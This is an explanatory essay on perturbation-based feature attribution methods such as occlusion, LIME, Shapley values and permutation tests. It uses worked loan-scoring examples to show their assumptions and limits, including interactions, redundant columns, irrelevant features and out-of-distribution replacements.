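# The limits of perturbation-based explanations, and why they carry over poorly to time series, graphs and other non-tabular data

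## What is a perturbation-based explanation?

Machine-learning models turn an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output, such as a score or a label. Many of them, especially deep neural networks, use so many numerical steps that nobody can find the reason for an output by inspecting the model. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply such reasons. One of the most common kinds it produces is the perturbation-based explanation, which accounts for a model's output by changing or removing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) gives the working rule that a part of the input counts as important if removing it changes the output considerably.

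*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this reasoning to the "method of difference" of the 19th-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who looked for causes by comparing a case with some circumstance to a case without it. Psychologists use the term "subtractive counterfactual" for the same reasoning, in which a person removes one event from a story and asks whether the ending changes.

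A bank might use a model to score loan applications. Each application is a row in a table, with columns such as employment, debts and credit history, and the model gives it a number of points. To explain a score to an applicant, a loan officer can change the employment entry in that applicant's row, run the model again and see how far the score falls. If it falls by 14 points, but stays the same when she changes the postcode instead, she can begin to explain the score. Each column here is a feature, a part of the input that she changes and scores as a unit. An attribution is the number that an explanation assigns to a feature as its share of the output.

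She cannot delete the employment entry, though, because most models need a value in every column. She has to replace it with another value, and the attribution will depend on which one she picks.

### Three choices

Covert and colleagues found that 26 published methods, many of which looked unrelated, differ in three respects: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the effects. Any option for one can be combined with any option for the others, and the researchers built and compared more than 60 new methods this way.

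Removing features requires defining a value function F. Let f be the model, x the input with its d features, and S a subset of those features. F(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their values and the rest are replaced. Covert and colleagues set two conditions on F. When S contains every feature, F(S) must equal f(x), the ordinary output. F(S) must also not depend on the original values of the features outside S, since otherwise some of their information remains. Blurring part of a photograph violates the second condition because a blurred mountain still has roughly the outline of a mountain.

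Most methods measure the model's behaviour by its prediction, here the score. Others use the loss, a number for how wrong the prediction was. Suppose an applicant with a high score later defaults. Her steady job raised the score, so it gets a positive attribution in an explanation of the prediction, but a negative one in an explanation of the model's accuracy, because it moved the prediction further from what happened. The formulas below explain predictions, and replacing F with the negative of the loss makes them explain accuracy.

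F has a value for each of the 2^d sets that d features form, so a method has to summarize them. Most methods condense these values into one attribution per feature. Some return only a short list of the features that matter.

### What to put in a feature's place

A toy version of the bank's model makes the options concrete. Let a be 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 if not, let b be 1 for a long credit history and 0 for a short one, and let the score be

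f = 10a + 5b + 4ab.

The last term is a bonus of 4 points for applicants who have both. An applicant with a = b = 1 scores 19. Suppose also that 60% of all applicants have a steady job, but 90% of those with a long credit history do. The officer now removes the job and keeps the credit history, so she needs F({b}).

- A baseline is a fixed replacement, such as zero, the column's mean or a grey patch in an image. With zero, F({b}) is 5, and removing the job costs 14 points.
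- Marginal replacement draws the value from the data without regard to the features that were kept, and averages the outputs. F({b}) is 5 + 14 × 0.6 = 13.4, and the job is worth 5.6 points.
- Conditional replacement draws the value from its distribution given the features that were kept. F({b}) is 5 + 14 × 0.9 = 17.6, and the job is worth 1.4 points.
- A generated replacement comes from a second model that fills in missing parts of an input. One draw gives an output of 5 or 19; the average of many draws approaches the conditional figure if the second model has learned the data well.

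So the same job is worth 14, 5.6 or 1.4 points for the same applicant and model, depending on the comparison. The baseline compares her with someone who has no steady job, marginal replacement compares her with applicants at large, and conditional replacement compares her with applicants whose credit history is as long as hers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the marginal and conditional versions of F agree only when the features are independent, and the columns of a loan table rarely are.

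One alternative is to train a separate model for every set of columns. Nothing then needs replacing, but the explanation describes the whole family of models, while the bank uses only one of them.

The rest of the example uses the baseline of zero. F is then 0 with both features replaced, 10 with only the job kept, 5 with only the credit history kept, and 19 with both kept.

### Occlusion

The simplest summary removes one feature at a time. With D for the set of all features, the attribution of feature i is

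F(D) − F(D without i).

One runs the model on the original input, replaces a single feature, runs the model again and calculates the difference between the two outputs. One then restores that feature and repeats the process with the next.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the technique for image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to find out whether a network was recognising the object in a picture or just its surroundings, so they slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if a ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

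For the loan applicant, occlusion gives the job 19 − 5 = 14 points and the credit history 19 − 10 = 9. These add up to 23, although the score is only 19. The 4-point bonus applies only when both features are present, so removing either one removes the whole bonus, and occlusion counts it twice.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single input. The simple model is usually linear, so its output is a constant plus one weight for each feature that is present.

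1. Describe the input as a row of switches, one per feature, all set to "present". For a text the switches can stand for words, for an image they can stand for patches of similar pixels.
2. Turn a random selection of switches off, and repeat this many times.
3. Turn each row of switches back into an input the model can take, with replacements where a switch is off, and record the model's output.
4. Give each perturbed copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
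5. Fit the linear model to the recorded outputs. Its weights are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the constant w₀ and the weights wᵢ that minimise

Σ π(S) · (w₀ + Σ wᵢ − F(S))² + Ω.

The outer sum runs over the perturbed copies, and the inner sum runs over the features that each copy keeps. π(S) is the closeness weight, which Ribeiro and colleagues define to decrease exponentially with the squared distance from the original. Ω penalizes complexity. In their experiments, it caps the number of features with nonzero weights so that a person can understand the explanation.

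LIME can reveal problems that don't show up in a classifier's accuracy. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class.

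In the loan example, with no penalty and all four outputs weighted equally, the best linear model has a constant of −1 and slopes of 12 for the job and 7 for the credit history. It returns −1, 11, 6 and 18 where the bank's model returns 0, 10, 5 and 19, so it misses each output by 1. No linear model fits better, because a sum of separate terms cannot represent a bonus that depends on both features at once. Unequal weights change the slopes. If each removed feature halves the weight of a copy, the slopes are about 12.7 and 7.7.

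### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a joint profit among players. Applied to a model, it is a feature's average effect on F over all orders in which the features can be restored. To compute it, one starts with every feature replaced, restores them one at a time, and records how much F changes at each step. One repeats this for every order and averages each feature's changes.

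With two features there are two orders. If the job comes first, it adds 10 points and the credit history then adds 9. If the credit history comes first, it adds 5 and the job then adds 14. The averages are 12 for the job and 7 for the credit history. They sum to 19, which is the difference between F with everything kept and F with nothing kept, because every order starts with nothing kept and ends with everything kept.

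The general formula collects the orders that have the same features ahead of feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ F(S with i) − F(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the best-known argument for using the Shapley value. They considered explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, and required three properties. The sum must match the model's output (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall (consistency).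 Only the Shapley value has all three properties. But the proof assumes a fixed way of replacing missing features, and a bank that changes the replacement gets a different Shapley value. If half of all applicants have a long credit history, marginal replacement yields 4.9 for the job and 3.8 for the credit history. These add up to 8.7, the difference between the average score of 10.3 and this applicant's 19.

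Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's linear fit returns the Shapley value if a particular set of weights replaces LIME's own. Those weights are infinite for the copy with everything kept and the copy with everything replaced, so the fit has to be exact on both. In the example, the constant becomes 0, the slopes are again 12 and 7, and the fit matches the outputs 0 and 19 but misses the two in between by 2 each. This procedure is called Kernel SHAP, and the wider family is called SHAP. The equally weighted fit agrees with the Shapley value here only because the example is so small. Covert and colleagues point out that equal weights lead to the Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory, which counts every set S the same. With three or more features, the Banzhaf and Shapley values can differ.

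Under the zero baseline, each method attributes 10 + 4q points to the job, where q is the weight the method places on cases with the credit history present. The value of q is 1 for occlusion, 1/2 for the Shapley value and 2/3 for the LIME fit with halved weights. All three methods credit the job with the 10 points it earns alone, and they differ only in how much of the 4-point bonus they add.

### One prediction or the whole model

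The explanations so far are local, meaning that each one explains a single prediction for one applicant. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The classic example is the permutation test, which shuffles one column's values among all the applicants and measures how much the model's error rises. Local and global explanations can differ widely. A past bankruptcy may cause one application to be rejected, yet shuffling the bankruptcy column may hardly change the average error, because few applicants have been bankrupt.

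In the scheme of Covert and colleagues, the methods line up as follows.

| Method | Replacement | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | baseline | one prediction | one feature removed at a time |
| LIME for images | baseline | one prediction | linear fit |
| LIME for tables | random value that depends on the original one | one prediction | linear fit |
| Kernel SHAP | marginal | one prediction | Shapley value |
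| Permutation test | marginal | error over the dataset | one feature removed at a time |

LIME for tables is unusual in that it replaces a value in a categorical column with one drawn from the other categories, so "removing" an answer from a yes/no column always reverses it. This is not full removal by the test that Covert and colleagues set for F, because the replacement still depends on the original value.

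The main alternative to perturbation is the gradient. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) sorts most recent attribution methods into these two families. Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures the effect of a vanishingly small change. For the loan applicant, the derivatives are 14 and 9, which match the occlusion values only because the score is linear in each feature taken alone. Suppose the bank gave 10 points to anyone with an income above some threshold. For an applicant well above it, the derivative is zero, but replacing her income with zero lowers her score by 10 points.

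Computing gradients takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, according to Ivanovs and colleagues, but it requires a model with useful derivatives and access to its internals. A perturbation-based explanation only requires the ability to run the model, so the same code can explain a neural network, a set of decision trees or a scoring service that a bank rents from another company.

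### What the methods assume

Sarpong and Commey write that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method," so anyone who takes 12 and 7 as the explanation of the loan score also accepts the assumptions behind those numbers.

One assumption is that the input divides into features that each have their own importance, so that one number can represent each feature's contribution and the numbers can be added. In a table of loan data, the features are the columns. LIME also assumes that a linear model approximates the real model closely enough near the input being explained.

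Another assumption concerns how a feature is removed. The replacement has to take away the feature's information without adding any of its own. We also have to be able to learn something about the real row from the model's output for the altered one, even if no real applicant resembles the altered row. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional replacement. They show that two common shortcuts can give the same result: marginal replacement if the features are independent, and plugging in the mean if the features are independent and the model is linear.

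The last, practical assumption is that one can run the model often enough. Even twenty columns have more than a million subsets, so for most models LIME and Shapley attributions are estimates from a sample of those subsets.

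## What if no single feature is important by itself?

The methods disagreed about only 4 of the loan applicant's 19 points, the bonus for having both a steady job and a long credit history. Most of her score came from individual features, so the attributions were still a fair guide to the model. In some models, little or none of the output comes from individual features. The smallest of these models have only two features and four possible inputs, so we can compute every attribution exactly and rule out sampling as the cause of any fault in the explanation.

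### Either, both or exactly one

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a steady job or a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower can't. The model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Let a be 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 if not, and let b be the same for a guarantor. Consider an applicant who has both, with a baseline of 0 for each feature. F is then 0 when both features are replaced and 1 when only one or neither is replaced.

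Occlusion removes the job, and the output stays at 1 because the guarantor is enough. It then restores the job and removes the guarantor, and the output stays at 1 again. Both features get an attribution of 0, even though the approval requires at least one of them. The Shapley value does better because it averages over the orders in which the features can be added. Whichever feature is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets 0.5.

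A stricter bank might require both a job and a guarantor. The feature added second then raises the output from 0 to 1, so each feature again has a Shapley value of 0.5. An applicant who is thinking of quitting her job gets the same attributions from both banks, even though quitting would get her rejected only by the stricter one.

The third case is exclusive-or, where the output is 1 if exactly one feature is 1. Many staircase lights work this way, with one switch at the top and one at the bottom. When both switches are up, the light is off, and flipping either one turns it on. In the Shapley calculation, the first switch to be flipped changes the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes it back. Each switch's attribution is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0, the same as for a switch that isn't connected to the light.

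As in the loan example, the methods differ only in q, the weight they place on a feature's effect when the other feature is present rather than absent. At a = b = 1, the attributions are as follows.

| Model | Output | Occlusion (q = 1) | Shapley value (q = 1/2) | LIME with halved weights (q = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 1 | 1 for each | 0.5 for each | 0.67 for each |
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 for each | 0.5 for each | 0.33 for each |
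| Exactly one | 0 | −1 for each | 0 for each | −0.33 for each |

Occlusion works well for the light switches and badly for the lenient bank, while the Shapley value does the opposite. No choice of q fixes this, because a single average can't show two different effects. Changing the replacement doesn't fix it either. If each switch is up half the time, marginal replacement changes both switches' Shapley values from 0 to −0.25, which shows that the switches are connected but not that each one reverses the output.

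Attributions shrink further as the number of interchangeable features grows. If an applicant has ten guarantors and any one of them is enough, the Shapley value gives each 0.1, and someone skimming the list could conclude that guarantors hardly matter.

These small attributions can lead people to discard features that matter. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes how practitioners commonly average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many data points, then drop the features that look unimportant. Averaging does help with the light switches, because a switch gets an attribution of 1 when it is the only one up. If all four positions are equally common, each switch averages 0.25, which is still low for a switch that reverses the output every time someone flips it.

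### Scores for pairs and groups

One repair is to report the joint effect separately. The interaction between a and b is

F({a, b}) − F({a}) − F({b}) + F(∅),

where ∅ is the empty set, with every feature replaced. It measures how much the effect of a changes when b is present. In the loan example it is 19 − 10 − 5 + 0 = 4, the bonus. It is +1 for the bank that requires both features, −1 for the bank that accepts either, and −2 for the light switches. A positive interaction means that the features achieve more together than separately. A negative one usually means that they partly duplicate each other, although in the case of the switches they cancel each other out.

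With two features, the Shapley value is a feature's effect on its own plus half the interaction. The job's value is 10 + 4/2 = 12 points, and a switch's is 1 − 2/2 = 0. Someone who sees the separate effects (10 and 5) and the interaction (4), not just the Shapley values (12 and 7), can work out what the bank's model does in all four cases.

This becomes harder with more features, because the interaction of a pair can depend on which other features are present. The Shapley interaction index deals with this by averaging once more. For features i and j out of d, it is

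Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · [ F(S with i and j) − F(S with i) − F(S with j) + F(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. And a new average makes new cancellations possible. Imagine a light with three switches that is on when an odd number of them are up, and suppose all three are up. For any two switches, the interaction is −2 if the third is replaced and +2 if it is kept, so the index is 0 for every pair. The individual Shapley values are 1/3 each. Anyone who looked at these scores would take the light for a simple sum of three independent contributions, when in fact any switch can turn it on or off.

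A score for the triple would reveal the problem, but with four switches, scores for triples would fail in the same way. Covering every such case requires a score for each of the 2^d sets of features, which is as many numbers as F has values. Even an explanation that stops at pairs is long, because twenty columns form 190 of them. The same columns form 1,140 triples, and a method has to estimate each score from further calls to the model.

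Another option is to remove several features together and score them as a group. At the lenient bank, removing both the job and the guarantor lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the pair gets a score of 1, even though occluding either one alone gives 0. Group scores suit features that can substitute for each other. They don't help with the staircase, where replacing both switches leaves the light off and the pair gets 0. Someone also has to decide in advance which features to group.

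### Duplicate columns

In real tables, redundancy usually comes from columns that contain the same information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows how adding an exact copy of a column affects Shapley values under conditional replacement.

In the loan example, their formulas rank the job below the credit history, but above it once the credit history is duplicated. As before, 60% of applicants have a steady job, half have a long credit history, and 90% of those with a long history have a job. With two columns, the job gets 3.9 points and the credit history 4.8. Suppose the table has a third column that always matches the credit history, and the explanation counts it as a feature. The job then gets 3.1 points, and the credit history and its copy get 2.8 each. The total is 8.7 in both cases, and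 every real applicant's score is the same as before.

This happens because of the orders in which the features are added. Once one copy has been added, the other contributes nothing, so each copy contributes only when it comes before the other. The job now follows at least one copy in two thirds of the orders, up from half, and in those orders it contributes only 1.4 points, compared to 6.45 when it comes first.

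Kumar and colleagues point out that two auditors checking the same function for fairness can get different figures for a sensitive column, such as ethnicity. This can happen when a harmless column correlates perfectly with the sensitive one and only one auditor counts the harmless column as a feature.

Treating the duplicates as one feature restores the original 3.9 and 4.8. The merging has to happen before the calculation, because adding up the copies' separate attributions gives 5.6. Another fix, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to Frye and colleagues, keeps only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the extra column is a consequence of the credit history, it gets 0 and the other two columns return to their original figures. This fix requires some knowledge of what causes what, and Kumar and colleagues consider the attributions' strong sensitivity to that knowledge a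 significant limitation.

Near-duplicates also make rankings unstable when a developer retrains the model. Two training runs with different random seeds can produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on the first column and the other mostly on its near-copy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, under such conditions, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete. A faithful ranking has to change when the model relies on the other column, and the obvious way to keep it stable is to leave the two columns tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. According to the paper, SHAP is not at fault, since it "correctly computes Shapley values for each model"; the problem comes from explaining one model at a time.

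### What the axioms justify

Besides Lundberg and Lee's three properties, there is a traditional list of axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies. Kumar and colleagues examine this list, which has three entries apart from the requirement that the attributions add up to the total:

- Symmetry: two features that make the same contribution to every set get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes F gets zero.
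- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under those two.

Symmetry and the dummy axiom are easy to defend. Additivity singles out the Shapley value among the remaining candidates, but its justification is weaker. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

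Additivity works well for models that are themselves sums. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is roughly what a statistician would have reported. Without additivity, we could satisfy the other axioms by giving zero to dummy features and splitting the total equally among the other features. That would be useless for a linear model because a feature with a huge coefficient would get as much as one with a tiny one.

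But Kumar and colleagues show that the Shapley value itself divides the output equally among the features when the model is a product. Let f(x) = x₁x₂…x_d, where the features are independent and each has an average of zero. Replacing any feature makes the average output zero, so F is zero for every set of features except the full one, and each feature gets f(x)/d, whatever the feature's own value. With d = 2, x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.5, the output is 5 and each feature gets 2.5.

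Whether equal credit is a mistake depends on what a person wants to know, which the axioms can't determine. Equal credit makes sense for someone asking what happens when a feature is missing, because the product averages zero when either feature is missing. It is misleading for someone asking which feature to change, because adding 1 to x₁ raises the output by 0.5, while adding 1 to x₂ raises it by 10.

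Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want credit divided up at all. They use the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of beetles that grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. Lipton argues that temperature is the better explanation because it is necessary, whereas either mutation could take the place of the other. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values with a zero baseline are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Kumar and colleagues consider this kind of division fundamentally at odds with Lipton's view. The Shapley values do rank temperature first by a wide margin, but they don't show that the beetle needs the right temperature to grow long wings and would still grow them with only one of the mutations.

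Such misreadings occur in practice. Kaur and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP. Many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

### When an irrelevant feature ranks first

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who work on logic-based explanations, have made the most sweeping case against the Shapley value as an explanation. They start from a strict definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

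*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three yes/no features, which can be restated as a lending rule. If the applicant has a steady job, the bank looks only at whether her credit history is long. If she doesn't, it looks only at whether she has a guarantor. Suppose an applicant has a job, a short credit history and a guarantor. The bank refuses her. Her job and short credit history guarantee the refusal, and the guarantor is irrelevant because the bank only considers guarantors for applicants without a job.

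To define F(S), Huang and Marques-Silva average the output over all values of the replaced features, treating every combination as equally likely. The Shapley values are then −3/8 for the credit history, −1/4 for the job and +1/8 for the guarantor. The guarantor's share comes from sets that don't include the job. Keeping only the guarantor raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4, because half of the imagined applicants have no job and their approval depends only on whether they have a guarantor. The opposite error occurs for an applicant with all three features, whom the bank approves. Her job is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0.

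The same paper compares these exact values with the SHAP software's estimates on six small datasets. The software put every pair of features in the correct order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs. So a user may face two separate errors, because the estimates can be inaccurate and the exact values can themselves be misleading.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a model and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the Shapley value of largest magnitude. Their four-feature example behaves like a warning lamp that lights up when the power is on and exactly one of three sensors has failed. Suppose the power is on and all the sensors work, so the lamp is off. The working sensors guarantee that the lamp is off with or without power, so the power switch is irrelevant. But its Shapley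 value is 0.17, while each sensor's is −0.12.

The 0.17 is the switch's average contribution over its four possible places in the order. If nothing is known about the sensors, the chance that exactly one has failed is 3/8, so keeping the power on raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. With one or two sensors kept, it raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. With all three kept, the switch makes no difference. The average contribution is therefore (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4, or about 0.17. The general proof uses the same design. It takes a function that is 1 at every input that differs from the chosen one in exactly one feature and 0 everywhere else, including at the chosen input, and adds a switch that forces the output to 0 when it is off.

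*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the argument to features with more than two values and models with more than two classes. It also shows that the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction never involve an irrelevant feature.

These are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often a bank or a hospital would run into the problem. Huang and Marques-Silva give lower bounds for the number of functions affected, but call them fairly loose. With four features, the bound for functions that give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score is about 250 out of 65,536, and as the number of features grows, the bound falls toward zero as a share of all functions. The true share could be far higher, but even that wouldn't show how often the problem occurs in practice, because most possible functions look nothing like models trained on data.

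Reviewers have disagreed about the work. NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation* in 2023, according to the paper itself, but *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), which makes the argument with a small decision tree.

A defender of the Shapley value can reply that the guarantor's 1/8 correctly measures how much having a guarantor moves the average output, across different states of knowledge about the applicant, and that it was never meant to measure relevance in the sense of what guaranteed her refusal. I find this reply persuasive as far as the mathematics goes. But Huang and Marques-Silva can point out that earlier advocates of Shapley explanations promised that a feature without influence on the prediction would get zero. A refused applicant who sees a nonzero figure beside "guarantor" will probably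 assume that the bank took the guarantor into account.

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an article in the Mindful Modeler newsletter, offers a more practical defence. It argues against "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until someone has defined perfectly what it measures. The article accepts many criticisms of SHAP and similar methods, but mostly as guidance for research. This position seems reasonable for a developer who is looking for bugs and can check each suspicion afterwards, but it is less convincing for an applicant who gets one explanation and has no access to the model.

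Huang and Marques-Silva have since moved from refuting SHAP scores to trying to repair them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends giving up the existing scores wherever rigour is paramount and proposes a new definition, and *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) continues the search for a replacement. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), an overview of this research, attributes the problem to the value function F. It keeps the Shapley formula and derives a new F from the logical definition of a sufficient set.

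The simplest function of this kind sets F(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and to 0 if they don't. An irrelevant feature always gets 0, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. A relevant feature always gets a positive score, because it completes at least one minimal set. For the refused applicant, the job and the credit history each get 1/2 and the guarantor gets 0. For the lamp, each sensor gets 1/3 and the power switch gets 0.

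This fixes the ranking of irrelevant features and the light switches on the staircase, which now get 1/2 each. But the bank that requires both features and the bank that accepts either still get the same scores, 1/2 and 1/2, because a single number per feature still has to represent two different effects. The scores also no longer have signs, so they don't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Guarantees are hard to verify, too. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves argued in 2023 that, for one broad class of logical circuits, a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist for any score that respects relevance.

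### A limit for complete and linear methods

Attributions can mislead even when a model has only one feature, so redundancy and interaction can't be the whole problem. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so her single feature gets an attribution of 2. Her score is already at its maximum, and any change in x would lower it, but the large positive attribution might lead her to think that a higher x would raise it.

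Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of failure into a general theorem, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024. It concerns a user who has a yes/no question about how the model behaves near an input x, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. The user sees the attributions and applies some rule to get from them to an answer. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" that it can guarantee for every model where "yes" is correct, and its specificity is the probability of answering "no" that it can guarantee for every model where "no" is correct. The theorem states that

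specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user can do equally well by ignoring the attributions and flipping a coin. A coin that comes up "yes" with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) minus the average of f over some reference data. It is linear if, roughly, its attributions for a sum of models are the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

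The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near x places little restriction on its behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily satisfy this. The second is that the reference data include inputs away from x, since otherwise the average would depend only on the model's behaviour near x.

With one feature, completeness already determines the attribution: it is f(x) minus the average of f. Nothing in that difference depends on the slope of f at x. Kumar's example belongs to a whole family of models that makes this easy to check:

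f(x) = 2x + c(1 − x²).

For every c, the output at x = 1 is 2 and the average output is 0, because x² averages 1, so the attribution is always 2. But the slope at x = 1 is 2 − 2c. With c = 0 a small increase in x raises the score, with c = 1 the score is at its peak, and with c = 2 a small increase lowers it. A user who sees only the number 2 must treat all these models alike. If her rule answers "yes" with probability p when asked whether a small increase raises the score, it is right with probability p about the rising model and 1 − p about the falling one, which is the bound in the theorem. For models with more features, linearity lets one build the same kind of example as a sum of one-feature pieces.

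Interaction scores do not solve this problem, because it arises even in a model with one feature, which has no interactions. Restricting the class of models can solve it. For example, a user who knows that the model is linear can recover the slope exactly by dividing the attribution by the difference between x and its average.

The theorem also concerns only the worst case. It shows that no rule can be reliable for every model in a rich class, but a rule may be much more reliable on the models people train than on the ones a proof can construct. The theorem doesn't establish how often a user would go wrong on trained models. Nor does it undermine SHAP's original purpose, which is to explain how a particular output differs from the average output.

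Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing. LIME and plain gradients did better in some tests. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither method is complete. A gradient measures the slope at x directly, and LIME's ordinary linear fit need not match the model's output at x. So although many users like the Shapley value because its attributions add up to the right total, that property doesn't make them reliable when the question is about small changes.

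Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a raise of up to 5% would improve an applicant's score, an analyst can draw incomes from that range, leave the rest of the application unchanged, run the model on each version and count how often the score goes up. This is still a perturbation-based explanation, but it answers a definite question, and its sampling error shrinks as the number of model calls grows, however the model behaves outside that range. Bilodeau and colleagues found that such repeated evaluations can outperform more complex attribution methods. But the answer covers only the question asked, so an applicant who wants to know about a 50% raise needs a new set of model calls.

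## Can a model's answer to an unrealistic input explain its answer to a real one?

A bank might well receive an application with a slightly higher income, but replacing one applicant's value in a column with another's can create an application that nobody could send. Suppose the loan table has columns for age and years of credit history, and the officer wants to know how much age contributed to the score of a 60-year-old with 35 years of credit history. If she draws a new age at random from the other applicants, she may get a 22-year-old with 35 years of credit history. The model still returns a score, because its formula works for any row of numbers.

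This score is an extrapolation. Training adjusts a model until its outputs are close to the known answers for the training data, but this does little to constrain its outputs for inputs unlike that data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. The model's output for such an input depends largely on the type of model and on chance, so two models that agree on every real applicant can give very different scores.

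When an explanation method replaces correlated features one at a time, it can create an impossible row from ordinary values. For example, it might produce an applicant who is 22 and has had credit for 35 years. Because a model can behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones, the explanation can miss a feature that the model uses.

### Shuffling one column at a time

In *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) examined the permutation test, which shuffles one column at a time. If a table has columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be listed as pregnant.

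To find out how much harm this does, Hooker and Mentch simulated data with a known right answer. Ten features each ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and the outcome was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the sixth had a weight of 0, and the other four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained linear models, small neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. When the features were independent, the permutation test ranked them by weight for all three types of model.

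They then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9 and kept the weights the same. For the forests and the neural networks, the test now ranked these two above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for the linear models.

A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome is x₁ plus noise. A second feature, x₂, has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. When the two features are plotted, the training points lie along the diagonal of a square, from the corner where both are low to the corner where both are high. Shuffling x₂ scatters the points over the whole square, including the two corners where one feature is high and the other low, which had no training points.

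Take a point where both features are low, and suppose that shuffling gives it a high x₂. The right prediction is still low, because x₁ hasn't changed. But a decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training points in the same leaf, the region at the end of one of its branches. The shuffled point lies in an empty corner, so some trees group it with training points that have a similar x₁, while others group it with points that have a similar x₂. Those with a similar x₂ also have a high x₁, and therefore a high outcome. The forest averages all its trees, so its prediction rises, and x₂ appears to matter.

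The neural networks made less systematic errors. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind and found that their outputs varied much more away from the diagonal. Shuffling moves points into this region, where the fluctuations add to the error and make a feature look important. The linear models avoided this problem only because the simulated relationship was itself linear, so a line fitted to the diagonal was also correct in the corners.

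In another version of the simulation, larger samples removed the effect of weak correlations but only reduced the effect of strong ones.

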